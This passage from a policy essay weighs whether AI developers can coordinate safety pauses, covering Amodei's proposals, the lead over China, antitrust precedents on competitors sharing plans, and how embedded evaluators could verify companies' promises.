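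Some of Amodei's requests also fit the charge badly. He wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. Mowshowitz agreed with him on both. A company that wanted protection from regulation would usually ask instead for a single weak federal law that overrides the states. The charge still holds for the cost of compliance, since a small developer would find it harder than Anthropic to pay for audits and permanent evaluators.

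### China as the rival that won't match

The most influential objection in Washington is that American restraint would only help China. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, gave this objection some support by describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep it out of global governance, according to Alberto.

Amodei argues that America can slow down without losing its lead if it also slows China. He supports limits on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Mowshowitz agreed that the American advantage was big enough to allow reasonable precautions.

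On these numbers, this holds only for short delays. Amodei put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so Anthropic's six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it if Chinese developers kept their pace. In September he had hoped that slowing down might give alignment research "an extra year or two", which is at least as long as the whole lead. To gain that much time without being overtaken, America would need either a wider lead, which the export controls are meant to create, or for Chinese developers to slow down too.

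Alexander's imaginary supporter argues that China has more reason than America to agree to a pause, because it is losing the race. A pause that binds both sides would help the country that is behind, but that country would gain even more if only the leader paused, so its interest in an agreement doesn't show that it would keep one. The supporter replies that each country could monitor the other's data centres. In September the two governments agreed on a much smaller measure, a channel for reporting AI incidents. It could warn each side of the other's accidents, but it wouldn't show whether the other was holding back on AI development.

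### What competitors may tell each other

American competition law lets a developer act on its beliefs about rivals but restricts the most direct ways of making those beliefs more accurate. Any company may pause alone, announce the pause, or pause after seeing a rival do so, as long as it makes its own decision. Courts don't treat parallel conduct as illegal in itself, and a plaintiff has to show an agreement.

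Reassuring a rival in advance is much riskier. If one chief executive tells another that his company will delay its next training run until March if the other does the same, they may have made an agreement to restrict output. Felstead points out that such a pause is ordinarily illegal whatever the motive. A close precedent is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, on the grounds that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

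Competitors can get into legal trouble without promising each other anything. If they exchange plans for future products or prices, a court may infer an agreement. Courts usually worry less about old figures that a third party has combined. Even a public offer can be a problem. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, one of two publishers of newspaper coupon inserts. Its chief executive had told analysts on a call that Valassis would raise its prices, watch how its rival responded, and return to the price war if the rival didn't follow.

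That plan has the same structure as pausing first and resuming if nobody follows. A safety delay is different from a price increase, and no court has ruled on a safety delay. But a lawyer who knew the Valassis case would probably advise a developer to announce a pause without saying what it hoped rivals would do, which would make the pause ambiguous.

Competitors have two options that carry less antitrust risk. They may jointly ask the government for a rule, which is one reason so many of the year's proposals were requests for legislation. They may also agree on how to measure something, which is less risky than agreeing on how fast to develop AI. Digital Trends reports that Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). A shared perplexity test would be similar, but a shared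 limit on perplexity would be closer to an agreement to restrict output.

The Supreme Court held in 1940, in an antitrust case about oil companies, that officials' knowledge and encouragement did not excuse an agreement that Congress had not authorised. The White House accord therefore gives its signatories little protection if they later agree on a pace of development. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support, but he wanted companies to begin on voluntary standards in the meantime because legislation is slow.

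### What an embedded evaluator could reveal

Evaluators inside each company could give rivals some of the assurance that the companies can't safely give each other. They would check the company's safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the training process and finished models. For example, they could confirm that Anthropic had planned to start its delayed run in November and did not start it before January.

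Such a report could change a rival's beliefs far more than an endorsement does. Suppose a developer thinks its rival has a 50% chance of keeping its safety promises, and the evaluators would vouch for 95% of companies that keep their promises and, by mistake, for 20% of those that don't. If they vouch for the rival, the developer's estimate should rise to 83%, above the two-thirds threshold. If they decline, it falls to 6%. With the invented numbers used earlier for the staff letter, a company's endorsement raised the same estimate to only 56%.

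This would happen only if rivals saw the findings. The evaluators' first duty is to the company that lets them in and perhaps to the public. A full report could also push rivals to speed up, so it may be safest to publish only a short verdict on whether a company kept a particular promise.

Evaluators also see what a company has already done, but a conditional cooperator needs to know what it will do next. They might confirm that every safeguard is in place at a company whose chief executive would abandon those safeguards as soon as a competitor pulled ahead. An organisation that worked inside several developers would also know their plans, and competition lawyers would want assurance that it did not pass them on.

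Evaluators would be well placed to check the measure OpenAI proposed. OpenAI's perplexity figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, as Diario TI notes. An evaluator with the same access as an employee could run the same test on the same text at each company and publish only whether each model was above or below the agreed threshold.
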